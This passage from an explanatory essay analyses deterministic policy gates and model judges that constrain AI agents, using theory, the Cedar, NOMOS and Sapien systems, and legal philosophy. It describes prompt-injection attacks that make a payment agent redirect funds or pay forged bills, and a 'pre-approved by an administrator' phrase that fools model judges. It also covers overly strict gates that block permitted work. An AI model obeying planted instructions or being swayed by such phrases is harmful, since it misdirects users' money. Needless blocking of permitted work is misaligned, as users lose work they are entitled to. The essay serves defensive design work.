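| Rule with memory, which looks for a matching record | A refund to someone else who also paid last week | An $80 refund, if Maya had paid in instalments of $50 and $30 |
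| General code | The same, because code can't determine whom the user meant | The refund, if the code misreads the date of Maya's payment |

A rule with memory can also have gaps that are easy to miss. The two conditions above test the recipient and the amount separately, so if Leo had paid $500 in the same week, the gate would let the agent send $500 to Maya.

All four kinds of rule work best with tools whose arguments show what a call will do. In a payment call, the arguments are the recipient and the amount, but a call to a tool that runs Python contains a whole program. *Sapien* acknowledges that conditions on arguments can't establish whether arbitrary code does what the user wanted.

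### Violations that happen at a definite moment

Whatever its language, a gate has to decide on each action using only the history so far. This is enough for policies that an agent breaks at a definite moment. Once a transfer takes the day's total for one payee to $550, nothing the assistant does later can bring that day back under the $500 cap. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. If *P* is the set of complete runs that comply with the policy, then *P* is a safety property when every run *x* outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation *y* can repair:

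*x* ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*n* ∀*y*: *x*₁…*x*ₙ*y* ∉ *P*.

The assistant's cap, its revocation rule and its rule about emailing personal data all have this form.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must reject a run after a finite number of steps and based on those steps alone, so it also rejects every other run that begins with them.

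One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It allows everything in the first, then moves to the second when the program reads a file and refuses every message from then on. This policy would prevent the payment assistant from stealing a document by email, but also from reading an invoice and then telling the user what it says.

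The rule is blunt because its aim, preventing leaks, concerns more than one run. Whether an email leaks a salary depends on whether a different salary would have changed the email. A monitor observes only the run that happens, so Schneider concludes that it can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy. Such a policy rules out the violations but can also forbid acceptable runs, and in the extreme case it forbids every run. Some false blocks therefore come from the limits of monitoring rather than from careless drafting.

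A monitor can't enforce every safety property either. A rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a shared resource is broken at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before the sixty-first step.

### Why no gate can guarantee a confirmation

Suppose the owner wants the assistant to eventually send a confirmation message after every payment. This isn't a safety property, because an assistant that hasn't yet confirmed a payment could always do so later.

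After proposing its first payment, the assistant might pay and then send the confirmation, or pay and never confirm. The history is the same in both cases when the gate has to decide, so a deterministic gate must give the same answer. If it refuses, it blocks the payment even in the run that would have complied. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and the gate can't take the money back. A richer rule language doesn't help, because the gate must decide before it can check whether the assistant sends the confirmation.

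A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can hold an action back while reporting to the program that the action has gone through. Once the held actions form an acceptable sequence, the monitor releases them, much as a database saves a transaction only when it is complete. An edit automaton could hold each payment until the assistant sends the confirmation, then release both in order. Runs that already follow the rule would still produce the same actions, and no payment would go out without a confirmation.

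These monitors can enforce every safety property and some other policies. In the main class of policies that Ligatti and colleagues identify, an endless run complies exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far complies. The confirmation policy belongs to this class if one message can confirm all the payments before it. If each payment needs its own message, the assistant might always start a new payment before confirming the previous one. Some payment would then always be unconfirmed, and the monitor would hold the payments for ever.

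The more practical difficulty is that many actions have to happen before anyone can judge their consequences. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then undo the sending. A payment has the same problem if the confirmation must include a reference number that the bank creates only after processing the payment.

In July 2026, Ray proved the corresponding result for gates around irreversible actions, assuming that the predicates are always correct. A gate can enforce a policy that permits at least one run, without altering any compliant run, if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's language can recognise which finite histories are still acceptable. These conditions are sufficient because the gate can block exactly those actions that would make the history unacceptable, and a compliant run never contains one.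 The proof that they are necessary generalises the argument about the first payment. Letting the gate substitute a different action or decide at random doesn't allow it to enforce any more policies.

An owner who wants confirmations can still choose a stricter rule. Schneider gives an example in which a seller, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. Similarly, the gate could refuse everything after a payment except the confirmation. If the assistant planned to pay three bills and confirm them in one message, the gate would refuse the second payment, although the run would have complied with the original policy. The assistant could still pay all three bills by confirming each payment before making the next. But it could also stop after a payment, and the gate can't make it send the confirmation. Combining the payment and the message in a single tool would avoid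 the problem, because the assistant could no longer do one without the other.

### Looking ahead with a model

A gate can act earlier, and sometimes more selectively, if it has a model of what might happen next. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and so will try dangerous actions unless something prevents it. To interfere as little as possible, their "shield" corrects or rules out an action only if the action could lead to an unavoidable violation.

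Suppose a learned controller fills a tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 10 litres a minute, and the valve takes three minutes to close. A rule that acts only when the tank is full acts too late. A shield with an accurate model does not interfere with the controller until the tank reaches 70 litres, then starts closing the valve.

The result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model puts the maximum flow at 20 litres a minute, the shield closes the valve at 40 litres and interferes unnecessarily. With a maximum of 5, the shield doesn't close it until 85 litres, and the tank can overflow by 15. Jansen and colleagues (2020) later extended shields to environments where actions have partly random outcomes, but these shields still need a model of the probabilities.

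Ray describes gates for AI agents as descendants of shields, but notes that shields assume a finite model and conditions that software can check exactly. A tank has a few hundred relevant states, but a shield for an assistant that emails strangers would need a model of how they might reply, so it is hard to see how anyone could build one for most office work.

### Questions that no program can always answer

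Before deploying a rule set, an owner would like to know whether it could ever let an intern read the payroll, or whether every rule applies in at least one case. As a rule language becomes more expressive, such questions can become undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly every time.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) found this for one of the most basic questions about access. Its model is the usual table of who may do what with each file, plus commands that change the table. For instance, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The question is whether any sequence of commands could give an untrusted person a right they don't already have.

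*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005), a set of lecture slides, outlines the proof, which turns such a table into a computer. The rights in the table act as memory. Commands can test for, add or delete a right, and can create new rows and columns when the computer needs more space. The proof arranges the commands so that the untrusted person gains the right only if the computation finishes. A program that could always answer the access question could therefore predict whether any computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

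Harrison and colleagues also found a restricted class that software can always check, in which every command makes a single change to the table. But even creating a file takes two changes in their model, one to add the file and one to record its owner. They admit that the class isn't very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard this class is to check.

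It may still be possible to check a particular system despite this result, and the result matters less for a gate whose rules and permissions only the owner can change. But an agent that is allowed to share folders or invite people to a workspace changes who has access as it works, so its owner faces a version of the 1976 question.

### Counters that go down

Ray asks the simpler question of whether a rule set can ever refuse anything. A rule set that can't refuse anything gives no protection. The compiled email rule, for example, never applied because it read a misnamed argument.

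This question is undecidable if the rules can use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. The proof uses the Minsky machine, a simple computer that has only two counters and a numbered list of instructions but can carry out any computation. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter and goes to another instruction. The other kind tests whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine goes to one instruction. If not, the machine subtracts 1 from the counter and goes to a different instruction.

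Ray turns the machine into a policy that carries out one instruction each time the agent takes a certain action, and forbids the action that would bring the machine to a halt. The policy can therefore refuse an action only if the machine eventually halts, which no program can always predict. Enforcing the policy is still easy, because the gate carries out only one instruction per action.

An owner could give a policy such counters without realising it. For example, a budget that payments reduce and refunds restore goes both up and down. Splitting it into separate totals for payments and refunds doesn't necessarily help, because a rule that compares the totals is in effect testing their difference, which can fall even though each total only rises. However, the proof requires counters with no upper limit. A budget that can never exceed $10,000 has a finite number of values, so software could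 in principle check them all, though it might take far too long.

Ray also describes a class of rules that software can always check. It includes spending caps, revocation, and a requirement to log in before opening a record. Its counters can only go up, and a rule can compare a counter only with a fixed number, never with another counter. Three simplifications then make the problem finite:

- With a $500 cap, the exact total matters only up to $500. A total of $501 has the same consequences as a total of $9,000, because neither can come back down. In whole dollars, the software has to consider just 502 values.
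- Each payee has a separate counter under the same cap. If a run with a thousand payees can break the cap, so can the part of that run that involves one of them. The software therefore has to examine only one payee.
- No rule can refer to another rule's counters, so the software can search for a violation of each rule separately.

A daily cap stays within the class because each payee gets a new counter each day, so no counter has to return to zero at midnight.

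The search always ends and needs a manageable amount of memory, but it can be slow. A rule with three overall counters, each capped at $500, has 502³ combinations of values, or about 127 million.

Keeping rules within this class can cause false blocks. Suppose a company wants no supplier to receive more than 10% of the month's spending. This rule compares one counter with another, so it falls outside the class. The company could replace it with a fixed monthly cap of $5,000 per supplier, which is the same limit when the month's spending is $50,000. In a month with $100,000 of spending, the cap would block a $7,000 payment that the original rule would allow.

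### Three designs

Cedar, the language behind AWS's gateway, leaves out features to keep its rules easy to analyse. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that a rule can't contain a general loop, change stored data or multiply a number by anything but a constant. These limits let Cedar translate any valid rule set into logical formulas for an automatic solver. When the solver compares two rule sets, it always reaches an answer, finds any difference that exists and never reports a false one. In tests on example applications, Cedar took 75 milliseconds on average to translate and solve such a comparison.

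This analysis can find a false block before any user encounters it. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one rule in a to-do application lets everyone create lists and see which lists they own, while a second rule forbids interns to create lists. A developer tries to merge the two into one rule that excludes interns. When the solver checks whether the new rules are equivalent to the old, it produces a counterexample, an intern who can no longer see which lists he owns. The developer can fix this by limiting the exclusion to creating lists. A regression test would have caught the mistake only if someone had thought to include an intern viewing lists.

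Despite Cedar's restrictions, Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, could express the access rules of two example applications written for a rival language. But Cedar can't keep a running total, so to enforce the payment assistant's cap, the host program would have to include the amount already spent in each request. The solver could then prove that the gate refuses a $200 payment after $350 of spending, but not whether the assistant could ever reach $350.

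Cedar also handles errors differently from Microsoft's engine, which denies an action if a lookup crashes. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error and decides using the others. An error in a permit rule can therefore block an action that should be allowed, and an error in a forbid rule can let a forbidden action through. Developers can avoid most of these errors by running Cedar's validator, which checks the rules against a description of the application's data and flags problems such as reading a field that might be missing.

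NOMOS is more restrictive. Its rules for three customer-service domains can use only 34 predicates. Yu and colleagues chose this design so that the compiler's structural checks would need no solver and take only milliseconds. But a rule can be no more precise than the predicates on the list. For example, someone would have to write a new predicate that compares the requested flights with the booked ones to stop the airline gate from blocking permitted upgrades.

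Sapien restricts its rules the least. Related languages allow only simple comparisons so that software can analyse the rules, but Sapien's conditions are Python functions, which can perform any computation. No program can always determine whether such a function will ever return "true", or even whether it will finish. Instead of formal analysis, Sapien has the model that drafted a policy review it against a checklist. Any remaining mistakes appear only when the agent runs.

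Sapien could still use some of the simpler checks. In one of its policies, the model misnamed a parameter and left the real one unrestricted, and *Sapien* notes that comparing the policy with the tool's description would have caught this. Sapien also loses less by giving up full analysis, because each policy covers a single task. Analysis is more useful for rules that a whole company will use and edit for years, such as the thousands in XCON.

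### When finer rules block less

If one policy language can express everything another can, its best policy for a task is at least as good as the other's. But authors don't always find the best policy, and a richer language gives them more ways to make mistakes. The comparison between Sapien and model-written tool allowlists shows both effects.

The allowlists had to permit or withhold each tool for a whole task. This hurt their results on Toolathlon and also caused a failure on an AgentDojo task in which a user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The model writing the allowlist withheld the email tool because the user hadn't asked to send anything and the tool could leak data. But the to-do list required a reply, so the task failed. Sapien allowed email only after the agent had fetched the list, and only to the person who had sent it.

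*Sapien* also attributes the difference on Toolathlon to the policy's stages, which the agent can follow as a plan because Sapien shows it the policy. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with Sapien and without a gate, it needed 19.9% fewer steps with Sapien. With an allowlist, an agent that believed it needed a missing tool sometimes kept trying until it reached a limit of 200 attempts.

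On AgentDojo's short tasks, the allowlists did slightly better overall. Sapien rarely refused a call, but when it did, the agent had trouble recovering. Only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most refusals blocked the one change the task required, such as updating a payment, so the agent had no other way to complete it. On Toolathlon, by contrast, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry.

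The finer rules also gave better protection. The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and tested whether each policy would still permit the attack. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full Toolathlon set, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of attacks, compared with 32.4% for the allowlists. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95%, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for the allowlists.

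Some of the difference may come from review rather than the richer language, because Sapien's model reviewed each draft and the model that wrote the allowlists did not. Sapien's policies also took longer to write. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with an allowlist and 548 without a gate. On AgentDojo, writing the policy alone took an average of 43 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, while an agent without a gate finished the whole task in 12 to 62.

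## When does a more expressive rule bring the ambiguity back?

A richer rule language lets an owner write conditions closer to what they want, such as "pay only genuine bills". But people can disagree about whether a particular bill is genuine, and the gate still has to allow or block the payment. Making the gate deterministic doesn't settle what "genuine" means. A useless rule, such as treating a bill as genuine whenever its account number is even, can also be deterministic.

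### Vehicles in the park

In 1958, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but the rule might or might not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by cases that somebody has to decide. He later called this feature of language "open texture".

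Defining a rule's terms removes only some of the ambiguity, because the words in the definition also need interpreting. If a park bans vehicles and defines a vehicle as "anything with wheels that carries a person", it has banned wheelchairs and pushchairs. An exception for "mobility aids" would allow wheelchairs again, but people could disagree about whether it covers electric scooters.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year. He imagined that local patriots wanted to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but excluding it would do little to keep the park quiet and safe, which is the purpose of the rule. A sharper definition of "vehicle" would not help, because nobody doubts that the truck is one. Similarly, the $1,400 rent clearly breaks the payment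 assistant's cap, but the owner wants it paid.

Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), treats such results as a normal drawback of having rules. Because a rule tests a proxy for its purpose, it covers too much in some cases and too little in others. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because they disturb the customers. The ban excludes a guide dog that would disturb nobody and admits a customer who shouts. The restaurant could remove every mismatch by asking each time whether a visitor would be a disturbance, but then the ban would no longer determine who gets in. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a psychological study, argues that people also separate a rule's wording from its purpose when they assign blame. They may excuse someone who broke only the wording and blame someone who followed it but defeated the purpose.

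Louis Kaplow, in a 1992 article on the economics of law, asked when it is worth paying for precision. A rule such as "no driving above 55 miles per hour" settles the content in advance. A standard such as "no driving at an unreasonable speed" leaves it to whoever decides the case. Rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the better choice depends heavily on how often the situation comes up. If a precise rule takes *D* extra hours to write and saves *s* hours on each case, it pays for itself after

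*D* / *s*

cases. Suppose an owner needs ten hours to write a precise rule about bills, and judging a bill by hand takes five minutes. The rule saves time from the 121st bill onwards. This assumes that the rule decides as well as the person would, which is less likely for unusual bills.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 paper by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, tested whether a speed limit is as free of open texture as it looks. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, the researchers asked 52 programmers to automate a speed limit. The programmers, third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets based on speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded on a real commute.

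The researchers split the students into three groups. They told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave the third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

For the same 66-minute drive, Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports 498 tickets from the "letter" group and one from the "intent" group. The driver had rarely gone over the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour, but 498 tickets would mean about one every eight seconds. The single figure for each group is probably an average or a typical result, since individual programs ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

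Nobody disputed the speeds, but the students had to decide what counted as one offence. The law didn't specify this because officers with speed guns had never needed it to. Suppose the limit is 55 and a sensor takes a reading every second. A car goes down a hill at 57 for 40 seconds, slows to 54 for two seconds, then speeds up to 58 for another 30 seconds.

| What the program treats as an offence | Tickets |
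|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 70 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Every stretch above the limit, ignoring gaps of under five seconds | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 5 miles per hour above the limit | 0 |

All four programs are deterministic, and each is a defensible reading of "do not exceed 55". Police officers usually allow a margin of 5 to 10 miles per hour, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). A margin is fair because the car in the experiment went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

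Part of the difference between 498 and one comes from the instructions, since the researchers deliberately gave the groups different ones. The test also covered only one drive, and the students had no legal training. The test still shows how much a programmer can add to a rule without noticing. The students overwhelmingly told the researchers that they would not want the systems they had written to monitor their own driving.

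Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, describe the general problem that designers of an automated system must make all decisions about context in advance, whereas an officer can make them at the roadside. They suggest detailed specifications and rigorous testing as a partial remedy, but a detailed specification moves the decisions from the programmer to whoever writes it.

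Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough to translate a law into code correctly. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into a tool that advises the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The tools mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a law student took part. The participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools. A gate built in the same way would tend to produce false blocks, and its builders would have no reason to look for them.

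### Paying a bill

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". The account number appears only in the bill. Four rules, each more generous or more precise than the last, show what an owner gains and risks by trying to allow this payment.

**Named payees.** The strictest rule allows payments only to account numbers that the user has typed. "Send $200 to account 4471" goes through, and code can check it by comparing two strings. An attacker can't direct money to a new account, though a hijacked agent could still overpay the right person or pay them twice. The agent also can't pay the December bill, because the user hasn't typed its account number.

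Suppose the owner also allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. The assistant can now pay the usual electrician without being given the account number again. The banking rule that Yu and colleagues compiled works this way. In 288 runs with hidden instructions, their gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 runs the agent redirected the attacker's payment to someone already in the history, and the rule allowed it. The attacker gained nothing, but the user's money went to someone who was not owed it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs.

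Code can still decide whether a payee is in the history, but the owner must first choose how far back to look and whether someone who has only sent the user money counts. Yu and colleagues' rule counts such people, so a thief could become a permitted payee by sending the user a dollar.

If the rule allows payees named in a document the user points to, the assistant can pay the December bill and first bills from other new suppliers. It can also pay a forged bill, or a real one that an attacker has edited. When Yu and colleagues reran Progent, whose rules come from the user's request, 16 attacks succeeded. Twelve of them exploited two bill-payment requests that didn't include the account number. The NOMOS gate stopped those attacks, but it also refused the genuine December payment.

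At this stage, the check becomes hard to do in code. Code can confirm that an account number appears in the file, but a bill may contain two numbers, one in the footer and one under "our bank details have changed". Suppliers do change banks, but a fraudster could write the same notice. If the user says "the electrician's bill" instead of giving a file name, the system also has to decide which document they meant.

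Adding the word "genuine" to the rule about bills recovers no further payments. The owner adds it to keep the December payment while excluding forgeries. Code can test for signs that a bill is genuine, such as a matching purchase order or an account on a register of approved suppliers. Those tests would reject a bill from an electrician who came out at short notice on a Sunday and is not on any register. Whether her bill is genuine depends on whether she did the work, what price she agreed and whose account it is, none of which is in the file. To pay her without also paying forgers, a person or a model has to weigh the evidence, and will sometimes refuse a genuine bill or pay a forged one.

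A more expressive rule doesn't always bring ambiguity back. Looking up past payees takes a richer rule than comparing typed numbers, but it needs very little extra judgement because the bank has recorded the facts. Adding the single word "genuine" does bring ambiguity back, because the gate holds no fact to check it against.

### Where a deterministic gate hides its judgements

Judgements are easiest to overlook in the definition of a predicate. Escher and colleagues cite a benefits system in Colorado that asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars". The word appeared in no law or official guidance, so somebody had in effect created a new condition while writing the software, and the system then asked every applicant the same question.

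A definition can also change while the policy sentence beside it stays the same. To repair the email rule that read a misnamed argument, Yu and colleagues' compiler substitutes a broader predicate that checks whether the user named every target in the call, with no exemption for people in the transaction history. The saved rule still quotes the original clause, so an auditor who compares the clause with the rule's purpose could easily miss that the gate has become stricter. Yu and colleagues accept this because the substitute errs toward refusal.

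Labels on data hide judgements that someone else made earlier. A rule that forbids emailing confidential files outside the company tests whether a file has a "confidential" label. If cautious staff label everything, the gate blocks even harmless files such as the lunch menu. It also lets a salary list through if a manager forgot to label it, even though it has applied the rule correctly. Ray's proof of what a gate can guarantee also assumes that the gate's predicates are correct.

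The third source of ambiguity is precedence between rules and exceptions. "No vehicles in the park" and "ambulances may take the shortest route" are both clear, but a gate can't enforce them together unless it is specified which one takes precedence. Cedar and Microsoft's engine each have a fixed way to resolve such conflicts, as does Yu and colleagues' gate for one kind of conflict. If two rules require contradictory states for the same tool, such as an order being both pending and delivered, the gate detaches both rules from that tool when it loads them. The tool can then still run, but without either restriction, whereas a manager reading the policy would probably have asked which clause was the exception.

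One response is to leave more of the policy in ordinary language. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents by contract and statute, pairs a natural-language clause with a deterministic one only where somebody has coded the provision. The coded clause specifies only the conduct that the system must require or prevent, and doesn't have to restate the meaning of the whole text. A court can still interpret whatever is uncoded. This makes the code's limited scope clear, but a gate has to act in milliseconds, before a court could interpret the uncoded text.

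### What changes when a model supplies the predicate

An owner who wants to check automatically whether bills are genuine can use a model to judge them. The rest of the gate can remain ordinary code, but its answers now depend on a check that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model rates the risk that each bill is fake as low, medium or high, and the owner tries it on 100 genuine and 100 fake bills.

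| Rating | Genuine bills | Fake bills | Fakes stopped per genuine bill blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 70 | 14 |
| Medium | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Low | 70 | 5 | 0.07 |

If the gate blocks only bills rated high, it blocks 5% of genuine bills and misses 30% of fakes. If it also blocks bills rated medium, it blocks 30% of genuine bills and misses 5% of fakes. Blocking every bill catches all the fakes but also blocks all the genuine bills. The owner can also choose a setting in between, such as blocking all the high-rated bills and a random half of the medium-rated ones, which makes both error rates 17.5%. The error rates for these settings form a trade-off curve.

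The cheapest way to reduce misses is always to block the ratings with the most fakes per genuine bill first. Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and Ray applies it to gates. Let *I* be the information available before the action runs and *β* the highest acceptable miss rate. The lowest possible false-block rate is then

*B*(*β*) = the smallest false-block rate of any rule that uses only *I* and misses at most *β* of the violations.

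No rule, combination of judges or wrapper that uses the same information can do better. In the example, an owner who will tolerate a 5% miss rate must accept a false-block rate of at least 30%, whatever the surrounding code does with the three ratings. Ray's result applies to a single decision, before any refusal changes what the agent proposes next.

The limit depends on which information is used. Three ratings discard most of what is in a bill, so a better model reading the same bill could produce a better curve. But if a forger copies a real bill and changes only the account number, no reader can tell from the page which is real, though a call to the electrician could reveal it. Ray shows that extra information can never make the best available curve worse, though it doesn't always improve it.

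A judge also has to be able to use the information. Ray made two versions of each of 123 AgentDojo tasks, with the same action and instruction text. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge that saw only the action would be right half the time. Given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

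### The 23-judge test

In July 2026, Ray published a test of 23 judges, including open models, closed models and models trained as guards. Each judge scored the risk of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The judges scored a randomly chosen attacker's goal as riskier than a randomly chosen user task between 66% and 86% of the time.

Ray then set a blocking threshold for each judge on half the instructions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 500 different splits. The method, conformal risk control, uses known violations to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target. It works for any judge, however its scores are distributed, as long as future violations resemble the ones in the sample.

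With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything. At 10%, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78.0% of the ordinary tasks (95% interval 66.0% to 90.1%). At 20%, it missed 13.8% of the attackers' goals, but the upper limit on that estimate was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the judge met the target.

The result at 5% sounds like a verdict on the judges, but the size of the sample explains it. In its usual form, the method accepts a threshold only if

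(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target,

where *n* is the number of known violations used to set the threshold and *k* is how many of them it misses. Half of 35 is 17 or 18. Even with no misses at all, the left side is 1/18 or 1/19, which is 5.6% or 5.3%. A perfect judge would therefore have had to block everything too. The owner needs at least 19 known violations before a 5% target permits anything else.

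The same formula helps explain the 78%. With a 10% target and 17 or 18 violations, it allows no misses in the sample, so one harmless-looking attacker goal can lower the threshold until most ordinary tasks fall on the wrong side of it.

Longer tasks need far more examples of violations. Suppose an owner wants at most a 5% chance that any violation gets through in a task with ten calls. One safe method is to divide the 5% equally, which leaves 0.5% per call and requires at least 199 known violations. Few owners will have that many for a rule they have just written.

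The test was also limited because the judges saw only instructions, not real tool calls and the conversations behind them. They therefore lacked the context that determines whether an instruction such as "Send money to this account" is authorised. Gemma 2 9B is also far weaker than today's best models. None of the other judges was reliably better than Gemma, but the test could typically detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more in how often a judge ranked a pair correctly. The 78% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform with a full record of the task. The shape of the trade-off would stay the same, and examples would still be necessary.

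Unlike counters and lists, model judges can also be swayed by a claim that an action was approved. A running total of the day's payments, for example, doesn't change when someone writes "pre-approved" on a bill. Ray added a short phrase to the text the judges read, claiming that an administrator had approved the action in advance, but left the action itself unchanged. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

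### Checks that can only tighten a rule

The damage a judge can do depends on where its answer enters the rule. *Sapien* lets a policy put a yes-or-no question to a model about specific values in a tool call, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. The call must also satisfy everything else in the policy, including the order of steps and the conditions written in code. If *C* is the set of calls that the code would permit and *J* the set that the judge approves, the gate permits

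*C* ∩ *J*,

which can never be larger than *C*. A mistaken "yes" lets through nothing that the code alone would have refused. A mistaken "no" adds a false block.

The alternative is to let the judge make exceptions, so that the gate permits a call if either the code or the judge approves it. The permitted set becomes *C* ∪ *J*, and a fooled judge can admit anything. Suppose the code allows payments of up to $500 to accounts in documents the user pointed to, and the judge is a model asked whether the bill looks genuine. If both must approve, an attacker who fools the judge with a forged bill can get up to $500, but if the judge's approval is enough, the same forgery could empty the account.

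A check that can only tighten a rule can't recover work that the code already blocks. If the code permits only past payees, the judge can't get the December bill paid. The owner first has to widen the code to include accounts found in documents, then rely on the judge to exclude forgeries. The widened part still depends entirely on the judge, so the trade-off curve applies there in full. But the owner can see in advance how much is at stake if the judge fails.

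Sapien's questions are also narrow. "Does this email summarise this document?" leaves a model much less to interpret than "Is this action safe?", and two people are more likely to agree on the answer. *Sapien* presents the checks as a best effort and acknowledges that in general no policy permits only the appropriate actions, because some of what makes an action appropriate cannot be specified exactly.

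### Do informed readers agree?

Before anyone writes the code, an owner can test whether a predicate is clear enough by collecting real cases, including awkward ones, and asking two or more people who know the policy to decide independently whether the predicate is true of each. If they agree, the remaining problem is getting the facts to the gate. If they disagree, whoever writes the code will be settling a question that the policy left open.

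Escher and colleagues describe a similar idea from the law professor Harry Surden. He argues that software can represent an area of law when officials have so little room to reach different conclusions that the outcomes are predictable. Personal income tax is the usual example.

The overall rate of agreement can be flattering. Suppose two bookkeepers each look at 100 bills and each marks ten as suspicious, but only four of those are the same. They agree on 88 of the 100 bills, which sounds high. Most of that agreement comes from the many bills that nobody would question. If each had marked ten at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average. A standard correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, is

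*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which here is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Disagreement also limits how accurate a gate can be. The two bookkeepers disagree on 12 bills, and on each of those, any answer the gate gives will contradict one bookkeeper. If the owner trusts both equally, the gate's average error rate measured against the two must be at least 6%, however well it is programmed.

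A test for ambiguity has to cover the condition that decides the outcome. The disagreement in the speed-limit experiment was about when one offence ends and another begins. A test of whether 57 is more than 55 would have missed it, because everyone could have agreed on that. Similarly, two people may agree that an account number appears in a bill and disagree about whether it is the number to pay.

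The choice of readers matters. The teams that Escher and colleagues studied were confident in tools that gave wrong advice, so agreement among programmers proves little. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 15 countries, published under the title *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*. If expertise and a need to coordinate both push people towards the literal text, a panel of compliance officers might agree almost perfectly that the rent breaks the cap, while the owner thinks that blocking it is absurd. It therefore helps to ask readers both whether the rule covers each case and whether the gate should block it. Disagreement on the first question suggests that the predicate is unclear. If readers agree that the rule covers a case but think the gate should not block it, the case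 is like Fuller's truck and calls for a different rule.

Broad predicates about danger seem to do badly on this test. Ray cites a 2026 analysis by Turan that found only moderate agreement on how risky agents' actions were. Hua and colleagues' annotators also disagreed with three language models about whether an agent had broken a rule against loops by rereading a document.

A critic of the test could object that plenty of disagreement is harmless. Two bookkeepers may dispute whether a $30 cable is "equipment" or "supplies" when the assistant is allowed to buy both. In other cases, having a fixed answer matters more than which answer it is. People could argue about whether a daily cap should reset at midnight or at the start of business, but either is fine once everyone knows which one applies. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed answer can also be fairer than a flexible one, since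 consistent automated decisions can reduce the effects of bias in enforcement.

The objection is right, and an owner should count only the disputes that would change what the gate does, giving more weight to those that are expensive to get wrong. Suppose nine of the 12 disputed bills are for less than $50, from suppliers who refund mistakes. The owner could settle all nine with an arbitrary cut-off and lose very little. The other three are for more than $1,000 each, payable to accounts that nobody has paid before. A cut-off would also settle these, but only by refusing or paying all three without evidence about which are forged.

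## Can human approval or a model judge recover the lost work?

An owner can leave some disputed bills to be decided case by case, rather than setting a cut-off for all of them in advance. The gate can refuse a payment and return the reason to the agent, or it can refer the decision to a person or a model judge. Each option can save work that would be lost if the gate only refused, but each takes time or attention, or makes the outcome less predictable.

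### Telling the agent why

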